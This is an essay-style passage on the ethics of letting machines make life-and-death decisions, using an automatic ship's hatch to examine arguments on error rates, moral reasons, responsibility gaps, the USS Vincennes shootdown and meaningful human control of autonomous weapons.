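Suppose a machine must close a hatch when water reaches the sill, unless somebody is within five metres. Then a sailor appears six metres away, dragging an unconscious shipmate. The programmer can add an exception for rescuers, but then someone arrives who is trying to save a piece of equipment. Each exception is simple to write, but designers may not think of it until someone has died.

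Danaher doubted step 1 because in machine learning the machine infers patterns from examples, so programmers do not write out the principles. Language models have strengthened his reply since 2015, because they answer moral questions fluently without anyone giving them a complete list of moral rules. But models changed their answers in the experiments where someone relabelled the options, so working without a rulebook does not guarantee sound judgement. A machine would also have very few real hatch decisions to learn from.

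His other reply was that a machine with poor moral judgement might still make fewer mistakes overall. Purves and his colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake, which would look like this on a ship:

| Kind of mistake | Example at the hatch | Who would probably make fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical: missing a relevant fact | Not noticing somebody on the ladder | The machine for water levels; the sailor for voices and movement |
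| Moral: giving the facts the wrong weight | Shutting someone in to keep a storeroom dry | The sailor |
| Practical: carrying out a good decision badly | Closing the hatch too late | The machine, if its power and sensors survive |

In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine without such judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. It would be strange to prefer the soldier just because his judgement was sound. Similar figures for closing a ship's hatches would be a strong argument for the machine. But for both officers and the machine, a navy would need separate error rates for closing too early, which kills the people below, and closing too late, which endangers everyone else. A machine could halve total mistakes and still kill more people if the remaining mistakes were the deadlier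 kind.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accepted that a machine might one day make the same choices as a good soldier, but argued that something would still be wrong because the machine would not make those choices for moral reasons. They compared it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but cannot be moved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about an army of such soldiers, even one with a perfect record.

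They wrote that a machine's lack of right reasons counts against letting it make life-and-death decisions, but that this objection could be outweighed if the machine did much better than people. They did not call for an absolute ban.

*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) responds to the critics' comparison with soldiers by pointing out that real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons either. It argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason may therefore be preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also judged the critics' argument unsound. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much to a combatant whether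 a person or a machine does the killing.

The motive for closing the hatch doesn't affect the flooding that the person below faces, but it can affect what happens next. A sailor who shut the hatch to save the ship has a reason to reopen it on hearing someone knock, if the ship can withstand it, while a sailor who shut it out of spite or terror may not. Engineers could program a machine to reopen the hatch when it detected knocking, even though the machine would lack the sailor's reason. But they would have to foresee the knocking, so in practice the objection about reasons is close to the one about rules.

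If the machine has no reasons, we can look at the reasons of the people who built it. They may have wanted to save as many of the crew as possible, and they may also have wanted a cheaper ship, as the US Navy did when it funded damage control software. Saving money is a legitimate aim in designing a ship, but it would be an ugly reason for deciding who gets out of a compartment. A navy proposing an automatic hatch should therefore show that the hatch would be worth having even if it saved no wages.

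### Who would answer for the death

The best-known objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine could do something terrible for which nobody could justly be held responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, and considered three candidates for blame.

- The programmers could not predict what the machine would do once it had learned from experience. If they warned the buyer of its limits, they were not negligent.
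- The commander sent the machine into battle but did not control its choice of target. The more freely it chooses, the less fair it is to punish the commander.
- The machine cannot be punished, because punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move other people to pity.

He compared such machines to child soldiers, whose commanders do not fully control them but who are not mature enough to answer for what they do. He argued that a war can be just only if someone can answer for each death, so it would be wrong to use these weapons. His reasons were partly respect for the enemy and partly that the bereaved deserve to know who was responsible and why. A sailor's family has at least as strong a claim to know this as an enemy's family does.

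A simple automatic hatch would not create this gap. If a float switch closes a door at a set depth, its designers and owners know what it will do and can answer for it. Sparrow thought weapons with only this limited independence raised no new question. The gap arises when a machine learns and acts in ways nobody could predict. This leaves designers with an awkward choice, because a float switch cannot recognise a sailor crawling towards the door, and a system able to do so is more likely to surprise the people who would have to answer for it.

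In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility, agreeing in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine did. The master of an autonomous ship is already in a similar position. The arrangement gives the family of someone who dies a person to hold responsible, and it might make the person who signs more careful about switching the machine on. But the agreement carries little moral weight unless it is voluntary, and a master who would lose the job by refusing has not volunteered in any strong sense. The master may also face a capability gap and be unable to intervene at all.

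Pyle thinks existing practice can largely deal with the problem. Investigators can ask whether someone misused the machine, programmed it badly or wrote bad requirements for it. Where criminal punishment would be unjust, the Navy can still relieve a captain of command for "loss of confidence". She notes that military courts have sometimes protected commanders who did not know what their subordinates were doing, and expects similar arguments about machines.

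Her reply works better for the living than it might seem, because someone can answer for a death without going to prison. A family may mainly want a person with authority to explain the decision and admit any mistake. The reply works less well if the true explanation is that the system relied on thousands of patterns and nobody knows why it closed the door. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests building military robots that respond appropriately when people blame them. That might stop a machine from repeating a mistake, but it would be little comfort to the parents of the person it had killed.

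### A machine with nothing at stake

Sparrow went further in a later paper, *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021). He described Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. Zack will most likely live another ten years in poorer health if the doctors do everything they can, but if they stop, his organs could save three people. Adam asks an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

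Sparrow thinks most people would find this shallow, although they would see nothing wrong in using an app to work out the interest on a mortgage. Anyone competent can do that sum, but a moral decision belongs to the person who faces it. If Adam comes to believe that he chose wrongly, the remorse will be his, and the quality of the app will not console him. A machine cannot feel remorse, so on this view it never faces a moral decision. Its designers or users do, and they are responsible for what follows.

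That last claim seems to conflict with the 2007 paper, in which Sparrow argued that blaming those same people could be unfair. The two are consistent if he thinks that today's machines are not independent enough to relieve anyone of responsibility. The practical advice is similar in both papers. If the stakes are high and people cannot foresee what the machine will have to deal with, they have a strong reason not to use it.

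Remorse may not be so important. Perhaps it is one way people learn to notice what matters, and a machine without it could learn to notice the same things. People trapped behind a hatch would presumably prefer an unfeeling machine that got them out to an officer who drowned them and regretted it for the rest of his life.

The prospect of remorse may still influence a decision. Someone who expects to remember the choice forever has a reason to check once more, as the sailors on the Fitzgerald did. Engineers could program a machine to make one more check, but they would find it harder to program it to judge when that check was worth the risk.

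Adam's story is also a warning about machines that only advise. An officer who closes a hatch because a screen recommended it has still made the decision, even if it doesn't feel that way at the time. If Sparrow is right, a navy should not offer its officers decision support as a way of sharing the burden. It could give them facts, such as the number of open doors or the rate of flooding, just as doctors could tell Adam how well his father was likely to recover.

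### Whether ships need moral machines

In 2019, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined the usual reasons for building machines that reason about ethics and found them unconvincing. They argued that a machine can work where moral questions arise without having to answer them, and that people who want it to do no harm should ask engineers to make it safe.

Door handles, diving interlocks and crewless cargo ships support them, because each prevents or eases the dilemma at sea without a machine having to reason morally.

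Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied that there are good reasons to keep developing moral machines, responsibly, as machines take on more complicated roles among people. Safety measures chosen in advance may not fit a situation that nobody foresaw. For example, after an autonomous cargo ship picks up survivors, it would be better if its software could recognise that closing a door might now trap someone.

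It is much easier for software to recognise this situation than to decide what to do about it. Software that recognised it and then called a person would meet much of Formosa and Ryan's concern without making the final choice, provided there was time to call before the water rose too far. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, point out that neither side in this exchange argues explicitly from a particular school of ethics. That makes both cases easier to accept, but it leaves open whether a "moral" machine at the hatch would be designed to minimise deaths, respect each person's rights, or do what a good officer would do.

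### When the person in charge only handles symbols

Most of these objections assume that a human decision is the safe alternative. Patrick Hew, a researcher at Australia's defence department, questioned that assumption in *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*. He started from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room. Cards with Chinese symbols come in through a slot, he looks them up in a rulebook, and he pushes other cards out. His answers are correct, but he doesn't understand them.

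A commander in a windowless room full of screens can be in much the same position. Hew argued that commanders stop being moral agents, people who can deserve praise or blame for what they do, if the system leads them to handle symbols without thinking about what the symbols mean, or if they have no way to check that the symbols are true.

His example is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's system identified aircraft by the codes they sent in reply to its radio signals, and the airliner first replied with a code normally used by civilian flights. A few minutes later the system received a code that Iranian military aircraft used, and it displayed this code beside the airliner's symbol. The code had probably come from another aircraft near the airport, which civilian and military flights shared.

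The airliner's track number also caused confusion. It was first 4474, but became 4131 when the crew's data was merged with another ship's, and 4474 passed to a different aircraft. When the captain asked what 4474 was doing, he meant the aircraft coming towards him. At least one sailor seems to have typed in the old number and found the other aircraft, which was descending and gaining speed.

Pyle interprets the disaster differently, arguing that the automated systems had correctly indicated a civilian aircraft and the people made the error. Hew's account better explains how trained people could make that error, since the display had combined facts about two different aircraft. Hew did not claim to have shown that the captain acted mindlessly, which would have required knowing what the captain was thinking.

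An officer on a ship's bridge also works with symbols. An officer who has practised pressing "doors closed" whenever a flooding alarm sounds may do it without picturing anyone in the passage below. By Hew's test, that officer is in charge only in name. Hew concluded that designers should give people back the meaning of what they see, though one could instead conclude that a navy would lose nothing by letting a machine press the button.

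Hew distinguishes sensors that extend a person's own senses, such as a camera, from sensors that infer what is there, such as radar. For a hatch, this favours a microphone that lets the officer hear knocking over a display that reads "occupants: 0". The officer could judge the sound directly but would have to trust the zero. Even a sensible check can fail, as the air-pressure test on the Squalus did. Hew claims only that commanders need some means of checking, not that it would always save them.

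### Control that follows human reasons

If a person at the console can lack real control, perhaps a machine can act by itself and still be under human control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed this idea in a 2018 account of meaningful human control, which sets two conditions. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second is that it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

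A door worked only by a float switch would fail the tracking condition. The people who installed it wanted to stop the water and also to let the crew escape, but the switch responds only to the water. A door that also has a handle on each side meets the condition much better, because a person at the door can respond to the need to escape, which the switch cannot detect. Under this account, an automatic door with handles could be under more meaningful control than a door that an inattentive officer closes by remote control.

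Tracing is a useful test for the blank cheque, because a master who signed for a system without understanding it would not meet the condition, however willingly they signed. The account is less helpful when human reasons conflict. The owner, the master and the engineer behind the door may all have good reasons, and a machine that tracks one person's reasons will fail to track another's.

American policy on autonomous weapons is looser. The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from these reviews some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against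 sudden attacks, so the need for speed can be a reason to let a machine act first.

The directive covers force against enemies, not watertight hatches, so a navy could comply with it fully and still have no policy on automatic sealing. The navy could sensibly borrow the directive's reviews and testing. But the exemption for fast defences would be a bad model, because it covers systems that shoot at objects such as incoming missiles, not those that select people as targets. A hatch that closes too soon can kill one of the sailors it was installed to protect, which is a far worse error than wasting ammunition by firing too soon at a missile.
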